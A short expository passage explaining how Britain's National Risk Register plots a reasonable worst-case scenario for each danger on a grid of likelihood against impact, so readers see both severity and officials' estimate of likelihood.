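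Governments already have a format for rating likelihood and impact separately. Britain's National Risk Register describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each danger, from pandemics to cyberattacks, and plots it on a grid of likelihood against impact. The scenario is deliberately severe, but readers can see how likely officials think it is.
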